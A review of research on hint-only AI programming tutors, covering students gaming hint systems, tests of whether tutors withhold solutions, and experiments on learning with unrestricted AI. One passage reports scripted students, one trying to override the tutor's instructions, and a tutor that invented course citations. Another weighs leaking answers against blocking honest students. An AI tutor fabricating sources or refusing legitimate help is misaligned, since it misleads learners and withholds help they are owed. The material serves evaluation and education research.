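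Observers watched 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 in five maths classes during a two-lesson unit on scatterplots. To avoid drawing attention, they watched each pupil out of the corner of an eye for 20 seconds at a time, in a fixed order, and made 563 observations. Pupils gamed the system only 3% of the time, and 24% of them did so at least once. Yet gaming had a correlation of −0.38 with the final test score. Off-task chatting took up 11% of the time and had a weaker correlation with the score, −0.19, which could have been due to chance.

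| Group | Pupils | Before the lessons | After the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed most often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never gamed, similarly low start | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never gamed, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The fair comparison is between the top two rows. The 24-point gap is large, but with only eight pupils in one group, it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pupils who talked more with the teacher or classmates about the maths also scored lower, even after Baker and colleagues accounted for earlier scores and general achievement. This is probably because struggling pupils talked more, rather than because talking harmed them. Struggling may also explain part of the link between gaming and lower scores.

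The eight students who gamed the tutor most all started with low scores. Baker and colleagues thought learned helplessness, or caring more about performing well than about learning, explained gaming better than a lack of interest in the material did. This is a problem for hint-only tutors, because the students most likely to abuse hints are also the ones who most need help.

In programming courses, students can also game the system by resubmitting until the tests pass. *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments* (2019) describes an experiment with 46 students in a second programming course. One group saw only which tests had failed, another also saw the expected and actual outputs, and a third also got hints on how to fix the problem. Knowing which tests had failed did not help students enough and may have encouraged gaming. The hints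 had no detectable effect on performance, but an experiment this small could detect only a large effect.

### What a ladder costs a student who wants the answer

Suppose a tutor gives four hints, the last of which states the answer, and a student in a hurry spends ten seconds on each. For this student, the hints only delay the answer by 40 seconds. If writing the function would take ten minutes, the student still saves more than nine. Getting the answers this way for all 57 exercises in the Japanese course would take 38 minutes.

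A designer can make hints slower to get. iSnap, a hint system for beginners who build programs out of blocks, checks every two minutes whether the student's program is getting closer to a correct solution and offers a hint only if it is not. Four hints therefore take at least eight minutes. Marwan and Price report that students under an earlier version of this rule were less than half as likely to use help unproductively, for instance by abusing it, as students who could ask for help at any time.

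Hints can't be made too hard to get, however, or the hurried student will switch to an ordinary chatbot. A long wait also hurts an honest student who is stuck more than one who is happy to look at their phone for two minutes. Removing the last hint stops students from rushing through the others to reach it in 40 seconds, but leaves the stuck student with nothing to study.

### General hints against the answer

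Sale and Muldner tested the third premise directly. They gave 50 undergraduates up to 40 minutes to work on 12 algebra problems in one of two versions of a tutor. One version had only bottom-out hints, which gave the next equation to enter. The other had only general hints, which never gave the equation. The first general hint described the goal, and the next named the variable to move and the operation to use.

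Both groups did much better on the post-test, which they took without the tutor, than on the pre-test. After Sale and Muldner adjusted for pre-test scores, there was practically no difference between the groups. The analysis included fewer than 25 students per group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. But the result fits two earlier findings they cite. In an experiment with human tutors, students learned about as much from tutors who could only prompt as from tutors who could give detailed hints. Researchers who analyzed logs from a physics tutor estimated that students had only about a 25% chance of learning a rule from a hint, whether the hint was general or gave the answer.

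Students with general hints waited an average of 17.6 seconds after entering a step before asking for a hint, compared with 6.3 seconds for those who could get the equation. Students who used more general hints also tended to learn more, while the number of bottom-out hints had little relation to learning. The general hints therefore seem to have made students rely on the tutor a little less, without measurably improving their learning.

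### Programming hints before LLMs

Most trials of automatic programming hints have compared next-step hints with no hints. Marwan and colleagues recruited 250 paid online workers with no programming experience through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had them write two short programs in iSnap. On the first program, one group had no hints. A second group could get hints that showed the exact edit to make, with a written explanation. A third group could get the same hints and was also asked to explain them, with questions such as "Why do you think the system recommended this hint?"

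Both groups that received hints did better on the first program than the group without them. Nobody had hints on the second program, and only the people who had explained their earlier hints did better than the no-hint group, and only on the parts that closely resembled the first program. The hints gave away the entire next step, which a hint-only tutor tries to avoid, but people still learned from them when they had to explain them. The trial had no group that explained its own code without seeing hints, so explaining alone may account for some of the gain.

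The result did not hold up in a real course. Marwan and Price ran a four-week trial with 62 students in an introductory university course for non-computer-science majors. iSnap randomly gave about half of them the improved hints, with explanations and prompts. Those students scored about 7.8 points higher out of 100 on the programs they wrote in class. They also finished a homework exercise in 43 minutes on average, compared with 62 minutes for the others.

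On the final quiz, which they took without hints, they averaged 86.7% and the others 87.8%. A homework exercise without hints also showed no clear difference, but more than half the class got full marks on it. The students worked in pairs, and when a pair contained one student from each group, both got hints, which would have blurred any difference. Most students disliked having to explain themselves. When the researchers asked 43 of them which features they found most useful, only a handful chose a version with the prompts. One student complained about having to fill in the box every time they reopened the same hint.

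Other results are just as mixed. Marwan and Price report that a trial of ITAP, a Python tutor, found no difference in learning between students with and without its hints. In an early Lisp tutor, students who got automated feedback learned significantly more than those who did not. Students who got feedback aimed at specific misconceptions did better on an immediate test but not on a later one.

In these trials, hints usually improved students' performance while they had help, but only sometimes raised their scores on unassisted tests. Next-step hints did no measurable harm, even though they gave away part of the solution. None of the trials compared hints with a tool that writes the whole program, so they can't show whether a hint-only tutor is better than unrestricted AI.

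### Where the two theories disagree

Both theories predict that a student who pastes in a program without reading it will learn almost nothing. A trial in which unrestricted AI lowers test scores therefore doesn't decide between them. They differ in what they predict when students actually read the help they get:

| Comparison | If students learn mainly by producing the step | If beginners learn mainly by studying solutions |
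|---|---|---|
| Beginners get hints or full solutions | Hints lead to higher unassisted scores | Solutions do as well or better, in less time |
| Students must explain each full solution | Scores rise, but hints stay ahead | Solutions match or overtake hints |
| Students already know the basics | Hints stay ahead | Hints catch up, because these students need fewer examples |
| The ladder stops before the answer | Students learn more | Stuck students learn less |

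Sale and Muldner tested their students right after practice. They suggest that the benefit of general hints may appear only later, because such hints make students work out more of the rule themselves. If so, a trial that tests students on the same day would miss some of the benefit of withholding.

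## Tests without students: do the tutors withhold, and are the hints good?

Withholding solutions can help only if the tutor keeps doing it when students press for answers, and if its hints are correct and usable. Researchers can test both before any student uses the tutor, with scripted conversations, automatic checks and expert judges.

### Four acceptance tests

In *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, the designer of the eight-rung tutor sets four tests that it must pass before a change counts as safe to release:

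1. No solution reaches the student, whatever the student types.
2. The tutor does not block honest requests. When a student with a genuine question needs help with code, the LLM that judges draft replies may send back at most 5% of them for revision, and nothing may block a reply outright.
3. When students press for the answer, at least 95% of replies stay within the allowed hint level and contain no forbidden code.
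4. Nobody can pass one of the tutor's mastery exams by manipulating it, or because the automatic grading fails.

Ordinary software checks for leaked solutions and exam cheating after every change. The other two tests need live conversations, so the designer scripted four students. One is honest but stuck, one keeps demanding the code, one makes excuses for needing it, and one tries to override the tutor's instructions. A stronger LLM then scores the replies. The designer does not name the models. A full run uses about two dozen student messages and costs less than a dollar.

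| Run | Honest requests sent back (limit 5%) | Replies within the hint level (at least 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 54% reported, about 77% in reality |
| Second | 43% | 96% |
| Third | 0% | 96% |
| Final | 0% | 100% |

The tutor also passed the solution and exam tests.

The first result was poor partly because the scoring model was not given the course material that the tutor was quoting, so it marked genuine citations as unsupported. Most of the real violations were fragments of code, which a stricter detector then removed.

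The problem with honest requests took longer to fix because the system at first recorded that the judge had rejected a reply, but not why. Once it recorded reasons, the designer found that two thirds of the rejected replies contained invented citations. The tutor had been told to support every claim about the course with course material, and it made up sources when it found nothing relevant. The remaining third contained code that the hint level did not allow. These rejections were therefore correct, and the 43% came more from bad drafts than from excessive strictness.

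The final scores are encouraging but come from only 24 messages. These were split between honest and hostile students, so 43% could be as few as three out of seven. Even if all 24 had been hostile and every reply had stayed within its level, the true failure rate could still be about 12%. The designer also tuned the tutor on the same scripts used to score it.

Tuning a checker on its test cases can make the results very misleading. In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, Kadir (2026) tested a rule-based checker for maths tutoring. The first version caught 40% of the leaks in 200 replies, and it caught all of them after Kadir revised the rules to fit those replies. On 200 new replies containing 100 disguised leaks, the revised checker caught none, while an LLM that read the whole conversation caught 83.

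### Leaking solutions and blocking honest help

A tutor that refuses every request never leaks a solution, so leak tests mean little without a measure of what the tutor blocks.

Kadir had three Gemini models judge 599 replies by Gemini 3.5 to maths students. For 181 of the replies, at least two of the three judges thought the reply revealed too much. A strict guard reduced that number to zero, but it replaced 581 of the 599 replies with ready-made ones, including at least 400 that most judges had not objected to. The judges also rated the guarded tutor as less helpful.

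Gemini 2.5 Flash with a good tutoring prompt and no guard did nearly as well at far less cost, revealing too much in only 19 of the 599 cases. However, the judges and tutors all came from the same company, so they may share blind spots.

The trade-off is easier to see when the strictness can be varied. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) simulated 3,000 problems with a gate that records what each student has already received. The gate limits how much of the remaining solution a student could work out from the tutor's replies. Some of the simulated students only wanted the answer, and others really needed help.

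The table applies their results to an invented class that brings the tutor 1,000 problems. For 100 of them the student only wants the answer, and for the other 900 the student is weak but honest.

| How much of the solution a student may work out from replies | Answer-seekers who get the solution (of 100) | Honest students who don't finish (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14 | 127 |
| 50% | 25 | 54 |
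| 75% | 33 | 43 |

Tightening the limit from 75% to 50% stops 8 leaks but leaves another 11 honest students stuck. Tightening it further to 25% stops another 11 leaks but leaves another 73 honest students stuck. If half of the 1,000 problems came from answer-seekers, the step from 50% to 25% would stop 55 leaks and leave about 41 more honest students stuck, which might be worth it.

The best setting therefore depends on how many students are trying to extract answers and on how much worse it is to leak an answer than to leave a student stuck. Simulation can't settle either question. The exact numbers also depend on invented rules for how students behave, and some of the simulated answer-seekers could already solve part of the problem. But the general pattern probably holds for real tutors.

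### Hints from LLMs and from experienced teachers

*Howzat?* (Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues, 2024) compared hints written by LLMs with hints written by people. It collected 25 hints for each of four unfinished Java programs from real beginners who were stuck. Four LLMs (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Mixtral-8x7B) each wrote five hints per program, using five prompts, and five of the researchers, all experienced teachers, wrote one each per program. Neither the LLMs nor the teachers were told what the exercise was, so they had to infer it from the code.

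The researchers recruited 44 Java educators as judges, and 41 finished. Each judge saw one program and about 31 pairs of hints, and picked the better hint in each pair without knowing who or what had written either one. Software then combined the choices into a ranking. People tend to be more consistent when they compare two things than when they give marks out of ten.

GPT-4's hints ranked highest on average, followed by the teachers' hints and then those of the other three models, with Mixtral last. The choice of prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. The best prompt had the LLM work out what the student was trying to do before asking it for a hint.

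The educators' choices also showed what they thought made a good hint:

- Hints of 80 to 160 words ranked four or five places higher than shorter or longer ones.
- Hints that a 13-year-old could read ranked about five places higher than harder ones.
- Hints that said something specific about the student's code, beyond what to change, ranked about two places higher.
- Hints that suggested a different approach to the problem ranked about two places lower.

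An encouraging tone made no difference, and neither did explaining the general rule behind a mistake.

One of the four programs was meant to check whether a word reads the same backwards. Its loop had the condition `i == 0` where it needed `i >= 0`, so for most words the loop never ran. The lowest-ranked hint, from GPT-3.5, stated the correct condition. The highest-ranked, from GPT-4, pointed to the condition, explained that the loop would run only when `i` was 0, and asked whether the student had intended that. On a low rung of the eight-rung ladder, a strict test would probably count this hint as a leak because it identifies the exact bug, even though experienced teachers ranked it highest.

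The study used only four programs, so its ranking of individual models and prompts is rough. The judges also seem to have skimmed. They took about 46 seconds to choose between two hints totaling 500 words, which an average reader would need about two minutes to read. They may have preferred moderate-length hints partly because those were more comfortable to judge.

*It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) studied feedback from o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5 in an online web development course. Students who received longer messages were less likely to get their next submission right, which gives some support for keeping hints short. This does not show that length was the cause, since more complicated mistakes may need longer explanations.

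GPT-4 wrote the hints in April 2024. Current models are far more capable, so older results probably understate what a tutor can do now, but a stronger model is not automatically a better tutor. *CSTutorBench* (2026) compared small models as tutors for block-based programming and found that general leaderboards did not predict which would tutor best. A model's family mattered at least as much as its size. The benchmark had only 17 questions, so these results are preliminary.

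Students may not agree with the experts either. Phung, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, collected students' ratings of 139 GPT-4 hints in a Python data science course. Two experienced teachers then rated whether each hint was correct, useful and easy to understand, and whether it left the student some of the work. The teachers rated 105 of the hints as high quality, but students had found 37 of those unhelpful.

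In 10 of the 37 cases, the student seems to have wanted more detail than the hint was meant to give, so the hint may have been working as designed. Other cases look like real failures that the teachers' criteria missed. Eight hints addressed a bug in the code but not the student's concern, and four added nothing to an earlier hint, which matters particularly for a hint ladder.

### When the student has a different solution

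Many exercises have more than one good solution. A student might plan to find the largest number in a list by sorting it and taking the last item. If the tutor asks, "What could you keep track of as you go through the list?", it gives away no code but steers the student away from an idea that works.

Cen and Sonkar (2026), in *MUSE*, tested how often this happens by simulating conversations about 150 interview-style programming problems, each with a simple but slow solution, a better one and an efficient one. The simulated student asks for help, describes an approach and later presents a finished solution. The tutors were GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen3.8-27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 12B. They were told to ask one leading question at a time and not to give code in their first reply. GPT-OSS 120B also judged which solution each reply was leading towards.

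The tutors supported the student's approach, or gave advice that would suit any approach, in only 28% to 59% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of conversation. Starting with a question such as "What's your current approach to the problem?" usually helped. When the student's reasoning was sound, it raised GPT-OSS's rate from 34% to 53% but made no real difference to Llama's.

The tutors often stayed with the student's version even after the student had finished, when a better solution would have been worth discussing. In about 6% to 7% of cases they moved the student to a less efficient one. Tithi and colleagues report a similar weakness in LLM hints for logic proofs. Those hints were 75% accurate but did not guide students towards the best solutions.

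Cen and Sonkar improved Gemma's tutoring by fine-tuning it on generated conversations in which the tutor builds on the student's idea and suggests a better solution only at the end. On new problems, its rate of support rose from 51% to 61% when the student's reasoning was sound and from 42% to 60% when it was faulty.

These figures depend on GPT-OSS 120B, which wrote the simulated students' ideas, judged the replies and was one of the tutors. Interview problems also put more weight on efficiency than beginners' exercises do. Redirecting a student is not always a mistake. If the teacher set the largest-number exercise to give practice with loops, a student who sorts the list misses that practice. A tutor can't distinguish such cases without information about why the teacher set the exercise.

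### Simulated students are too easy to teach

Al-Hossami and Bunescu (2025), in *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code*, tested whether LLMs can plan a conversation whose questions lead a student to discover their own false belief. In their example, a student thinks Python adds before it divides, and so expects `1 + 3 / 2` to be 2. The tutor starts from the function's actual return value and leads the student back to that line, where the value must have been 2.5.

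The best of the 14 LLM set-ups produced correct plans in up to 91% of cases and valid conversation turns in up to 98.7%, as judged by another LLM on 227 faulty programs. But the researchers gave the LLM the student's false belief, and the LLM also wrote the student's replies. A real tutor has to work out the belief from faulty code and perhaps a short message, and a real student may not see the contradiction.

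In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how closely LLMs match real students by having them predict the student's next message in conversations between human tutors and middle-school maths students. With ordinary prompts to act like a student, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini made the same kind of move as the real student, such as giving an answer or asking for information, in 50% to 58% of turns. When the real student made a mistake, the simulated one made the same mistake at most about 3% of the time. Prompted models also gave correct answers too often and wrote longer, more polished messages than real students. Fine-tuning on real conversations made the simulated students more realistic in most respects, but they still rarely made the same mistakes.

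Simulated students answer in full sentences and are usually right, so a tutor may do well with them and still do badly with a beginner who types three words and has misunderstood the exercise. Tests with simulated students are more useful for finding faults in a tutor than for showing that it works.

### A tutor can pass and teach nothing

A tutor that answered every message with "Good start, keep going" would never give a solution or go above its hint level, and nobody could talk it into passing them on an exam. It would probably also pass the test for honest requests, because that test counts the replies that the judge sends back or blocks, not the replies that help. It would fail that test only if the judge objected to the lack of any teaching.

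Few studies go on to test learning. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of LLM tutors. They found that 76 had evidence about teaching quality or something stronger, but only 10 measured what people learned, and just one tested whether students could apply it to new material or remember it later. Not all of the studies set out to measure learning, but as Adak and colleagues point out, showing that a tutor keeps to a help limit does not show that students benefit.

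The designer of the eight-rung tutor makes no claim about learning either, and plans a controlled study to measure it. The study would compare students who have no tutor, the eight-rung tutor, or a version that may explain full solutions. All would take a test without AI two weeks after the unit ends.

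## Experiments on learning with unrestricted AI

A hint-only tutor is worthwhile only if students learn less with an AI that gives them the solution. In trials comparing unrestricted AI with no AI, effects on unassisted test scores ranged from a large loss to a moderate gain.

### Learning a new library with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found the largest loss. They recruited 52 people who had programmed in Python at least weekly for over a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several functions at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, and only four had three years or less.

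Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. They all had instructions, starter code and web search. A random half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution to both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts, but not writing code.

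Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Cohen's d was 0.738, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI would score higher than about 77% of the AI group. With 26 people per group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the evidence that there was a loss is much stronger than the evidence for how large it was.

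The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone in that group completed the second task, while four people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors come only from misunderstanding how Trio works, and Shen and Tamkin think that people learned by fixing them. This fits the premise that students build a skill by working through the points where they get stuck, but the trial did not vary the number of errors, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

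In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings in the second pilot only reduced this to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Other trials that don't monitor their no-AI group may well underestimate the effect of AI.

The setting also differs from a first course in ways that probably increased the loss. Participants were asked to work as fast as they could and received $150 regardless of their quiz scores. A student with an exam in two months has more reason to learn. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered later.

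There is less evidence on people closer to beginners. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a web programming trial with 26 people in each of three groups: no AI, free access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more restricted use of AI. In what appears to be the same trial, *Knowledge Markers* (2026) reports that 18 of the 26 people without AI succeeded, compared with 6 of the 26 with unsupervised AI.

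### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use:

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
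| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. So the AI group's lower average seems to come entirely from half of its members.

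The slowest people also had the lowest scores, and their behavior closely resembled the trial-and-error loop that worries teachers. But five people got code from the assistant and still did well, because they also asked it to explain. A hint-only tutor would have denied code to these five as well as to the four who delegated everything. Making people copy the code by hand would not have helped much, since those who typed it out scored about the same as those who pasted it.

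The groups are tiny, and one unusual person could move an average by 10 points or more.

### Children learning Python with Codex

An earlier experiment, reported in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar et al., 2023), found no such loss. The researchers taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. The beginners did 45 code-writing exercises, and half the learners could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that turns a description into code. After each exercise, every learner had to modify a program by hand.

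The learners with Codex completed 1.15 times as many of the writing exercises as those without it, and scored 1.8 times as high. They used it heavily, and according to Rahe and Maalej, who discuss the experiment, 60% of the group's answers on loops were entirely AI-generated. On the first test without AI, the two groups scored about the same, 61.3% for the Codex group and 62.9% for the other. On tests a week later, the Codex group did slightly better overall, though the difference could be due to chance. Rahe and Maalej also report that this group made more errors when writing code from scratch.

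With about 35 learners per group, the experiment could have missed a loss of almost half an SD. The modification exercises may also explain why a group that pasted in so many answers didn't do visibly worse. A learner who has to change a program by hand needs to work out what it does, even if Codex wrote it. If so, the experiment supports the view that students can learn from a full solution as long as something makes them study it.

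Codex was far weaker than current models, and a learner today could have AI do the modification exercises too. The experiment is therefore of little use for estimating how much unrestricted AI affects beginners now.

### More exercises, less understanding

Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, tried to separate two effects that may cancel out. Students who use AI as a substitute, by asking for solutions, get through more topics but may understand each one less. Using it as a complement, by asking for explanations, may improve understanding but reduce the number of topics covered.

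The researchers ran two laboratory experiments with students at a German university, nearly all of them new to Python. Students took a 20-question test, spent 45 minutes on up to 24 short lessons with exercises, and then took a similar test without AI. A random half could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) during the lessons. In the first experiment, the laboratory's software accidentally blocked copy and paste, so students had to retype anything they wanted to send to the chatbot or use from its answers. They repeated the experiment three weeks later with copy and paste working.

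| | Copy and paste blocked (107 students) | Copy and paste working (69 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per student with AI | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Share of messages asking for a solution | 42% | 64% |
| Share of messages asking for an explanation | 31% | 18% |
| Exercises solved, without AI and with AI | 15.1 and 16.3 | 14.3 and 18.0 |
| Improvement on the test, without AI and with AI | 4.8 and 5.4 questions | 4.2 and 5.0 questions |

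Neither experiment found a detectable effect on learning. However, once students could paste, they asked for about three more solutions each, and they did not ask for more explanations. This is good evidence that small inconveniences affect how much students rely on AI, and it suggests that a tutor could reduce solution requests without refusing any.

The claim that substitution harms understanding is less secure. Among students with AI, those who could paste solved 1.7 more exercises than those who could not. But they got 1.4 fewer test questions right than students who could not paste and had made the same progress. This second comparison is a problem because a student who solves 18 exercises without being able to paste is probably stronger than one who solves 18 by pasting, and would do better on the test even if pasting did no harm. Overall, the ability to paste made no detectable difference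 to test scores.

The same problem affects the finding that AI harms weaker students. Among students who had made equal progress, those with little prior knowledge got about one question fewer right with AI than without it. Without the adjustment for progress, they did about as well with AI as without it, while students with more prior knowledge got about 2.5 more questions right with AI. AI therefore seems to have widened the gap mainly by helping the stronger students. Similarly, Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that, a week later, learners who had already done well in Scratch, a block-based language for children, had benefited most from Codex.

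Lehmann and colleagues also studied 113 students in two Python courses at a Dutch university, where they had no control over who used AI. They estimated use by comparing each submission with 50 ChatGPT answers to the same question. They also used ChatGPT's outages, which made help harder to get at times the students did not choose. Handing in code identical to a ChatGPT answer lowered a student's grade on later questions by an estimated 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

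The direction of that estimated effect is more believable than its size, since ten such answers would imply a fall of 0.6 when the average grade was 0.95. Also, the grades came from homework that students could resubmit as often as they liked, with access to ChatGPT.

### How students come to ask for the solution

In the experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, students who could paste made 42% of their requests for a solution before trying the exercise.

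The Hamburg students whom Rahe and Maalej observed came to ask for code more gradually. Of the 23 who used the chatbot, 10 began with a general question, such as when a certain error occurs in Java, 4 began by asking for a hint, and 9 began by asking for the solution. Most had submitted at least two attempts of their own before they first asked for code, and nobody submitted generated code as their first attempt. Rahe and Maalej conclude that most of these students handed over the rest of the work after failing to solve the problem themselves, rather than setting out to cheat.

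Students tended to abandon their own code after the chatbot generated some. When the chatbot generated code between two submissions, the second submission was closer to the generated code than to the student's previous version in 62% of cases. Students without the chatbot more often improved their programs bit by bit. Students who said they used AI regularly asked for code more often and for general information less often, which suggests that people don't learn to use it as a tutor from experience alone.

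Differences between the two settings could explain the contrast. The Hamburg students had one hard problem and no upper time limit, while the German laboratory students had 24 short exercises and limited time. A tutor that gave the full solution after one honest attempt would still have given it to many of the Hamburg students. Their difficulty began after the attempt failed, which is when a hint ladder is supposed to help.

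### An experiment in which AI improved learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a learning gain, though not in programming. In proctored rooms, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A random half of the students could use AI, and about 70% of that half did.

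On a short test straight afterwards, without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 SD higher. They were still 0.21 SD ahead on an unannounced test a week later, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

Cheating may explain part of the gain on the immediate test. Students in the AI group broke the rules on that test more often, and the gain fell to 0.15 SD when Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted doing so. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the second result is more trustworthy.

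Contractor and Reyes also read the students' chat logs. They classed 46 students as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, 7 as having it do the work for them, and 20 as doing both. The 7 handed in essays that were 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone when they wrote another essay without AI a week later. On the test, they scored 0.24 SD lower than the no-AI group, while students who had asked for explanations scored 0.24 SD higher than that group.

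This matches the pattern Shen and Tamkin found, but with seven people in the crucial group, it could easily be due to chance. The grouping is also uncertain, since an LLM that sorted the same conversations put 18 students in the group that had the AI do the work.

### The pooled estimate

Contractor and Reyes then combined 14 other experiments that gave AI to some students but not others, then tested both groups without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). On this evidence, students who practise with some form of AI learn a little more on average than students without it.

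The average is much weaker evidence about unrestricted AI in a first programming course. Several of the 14 experiments used tutors that withheld answers or that teachers supervised. Four took place in medical and dental training, and three of those found gains of 0.4 SD or more. The selection excludes working professionals, so it omits Shen and Tamkin's trial. It includes a trial in which Turkish high school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4 later scored 0.19 SD lower than those without AI.

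Only three of the 14 studies are about programming. One is the Codex experiment, and another is a trial in Munich in which ChatGPT made almost no difference to what students learned. The third is the pair of experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes record as gains of 0.25 and 0.42 SD. Those figures match the raw gaps in final scores, but the students with AI were already ahead on the first test. After Lehmann and colleagues adjusted for that and other differences between students, the gains shrank to 0.4 and 1.0 questions out of 20, or about 0.1 and 0.2 SD.

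*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming specifically, records for each study whether students could use AI during the final test. Averaging the two kinds of test together would count some AI-assisted performance as learning.

### What separates the harmful cases

Setting the main experiments side by side suggests some explanations:

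| Experiment | Learners | Time for practice | Effect of AI on unassisted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers new to a library | Finished when the tasks were done, asked to hurry | −0.74 SD |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 | Learners set their own pace | −0.05 SD at first; +0.41 SD a week later on modifying code |
| Lehmann and colleagues, paste blocked | 107 university students | Fixed at 45 minutes | About +0.1 SD |
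| Lehmann and colleagues, paste working | 69 university students | Fixed at 45 minutes | About +0.2 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates, essay task | Up to 35 minutes, which most students used | +0.28 SD at first; +0.21 SD a week later |

Only the first result and the immediate gain in the last row are clearly distinguishable from zero.

The most important differences between these experiments are probably how much time participants had and what incentive they had to use it well. Lehmann and colleagues paid students one euro for each correct answer on the final test and let nobody leave early. Contractor and Reyes gave lottery tickets for correct answers. Shen and Tamkin's participants earned nothing for learning and could stop as soon as the code ran. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the loss from AI fell mostly on those who finished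 their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as their classmates scored just as well.

Homework in a first programming course is closer to the conditions in Shen and Tamkin's experiment than to those in the laboratory experiments, because students can stop when the tests pass and their mark usually depends on the program. Contractor and Reyes warn that they held study time fixed and that their result does not show that widespread use of AI will raise learning.

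The kind of knowledge tested probably matters too. An AI that explains how gene editing works supplies the knowledge that a test on gene editing measures. People have to debug for themselves to get better at it, and Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap in debugging. But none of these experiments varied the time, the incentive or the kind of test while keeping everything else the same, so the table can't show which of them made the difference.

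### Can chosen patterns show cause?

In nearly every study, people who ask for explanations do better than people who ask for answers. This does not show that a tutor that makes everyone ask for explanations would raise everyone's scores, because people chose how to use the AI. The weaker ones may have relied on it more, as in the Dutch high school class. Anthropic says it did not establish a causal link between the six patterns and learning.

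More data doesn't solve this problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. The study treats a pattern in users' practice records as a possible sign that AI did the practice for them. This pattern was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. Elite users may use AI better, or they may be people who would have improved anyway.

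In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) randomly varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. Lowering the cost caused participants to ask more often. Participants who asked for help did worse than the others once it was gone, but this doesn't establish that using the AI harmed their performance, because they chose whether to ask.

Steering people directly is a stronger test. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave everyone the same AI but steered a random subset of learners towards using it as a tutor, for example with written advice, a set sequence of prompts or a requirement to take notes. In four of the six, this steering raised scores on later unassisted tests by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. That is reasonable evidence that the way people use AI affects what they learn.

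The other two studies give reason for caution. In one, researchers at the University of Nottingham had 572 students study Esperanto with only a browser, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and written advice on using it to learn. Students who pasted in many of the questions scored below the average of those without AI, which is consistent with the other studies. The written advice reduced pasting but did not raise exam scores.

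## Experiments comparing hint-only tutors with unrestricted AI or no AI

The best experiment for evaluating a hint-only tutor has three groups of students do the same exercises: one with the tutor, one with unrestricted AI and one with no AI. All the students then take a test without AI. Results from only two of these groups are hard to interpret. For example, if students with the tutor score as well as students with no AI, the tutor may have prevented a loss in learning, or unrestricted AI may not cause one.

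Two large trials compared a hint-only tutor with both unrestricted AI and no AI. One took place in a first programming course in Munich and the other in maths lessons at a Turkish high school.

### Iris, ChatGPT or no AI

Iris is a chatbot inside Artemis, the platform where students at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) find their programming exercises and submit their code. It can access the exercise, the student's program and the automatic test results, so students don't need to paste them in.

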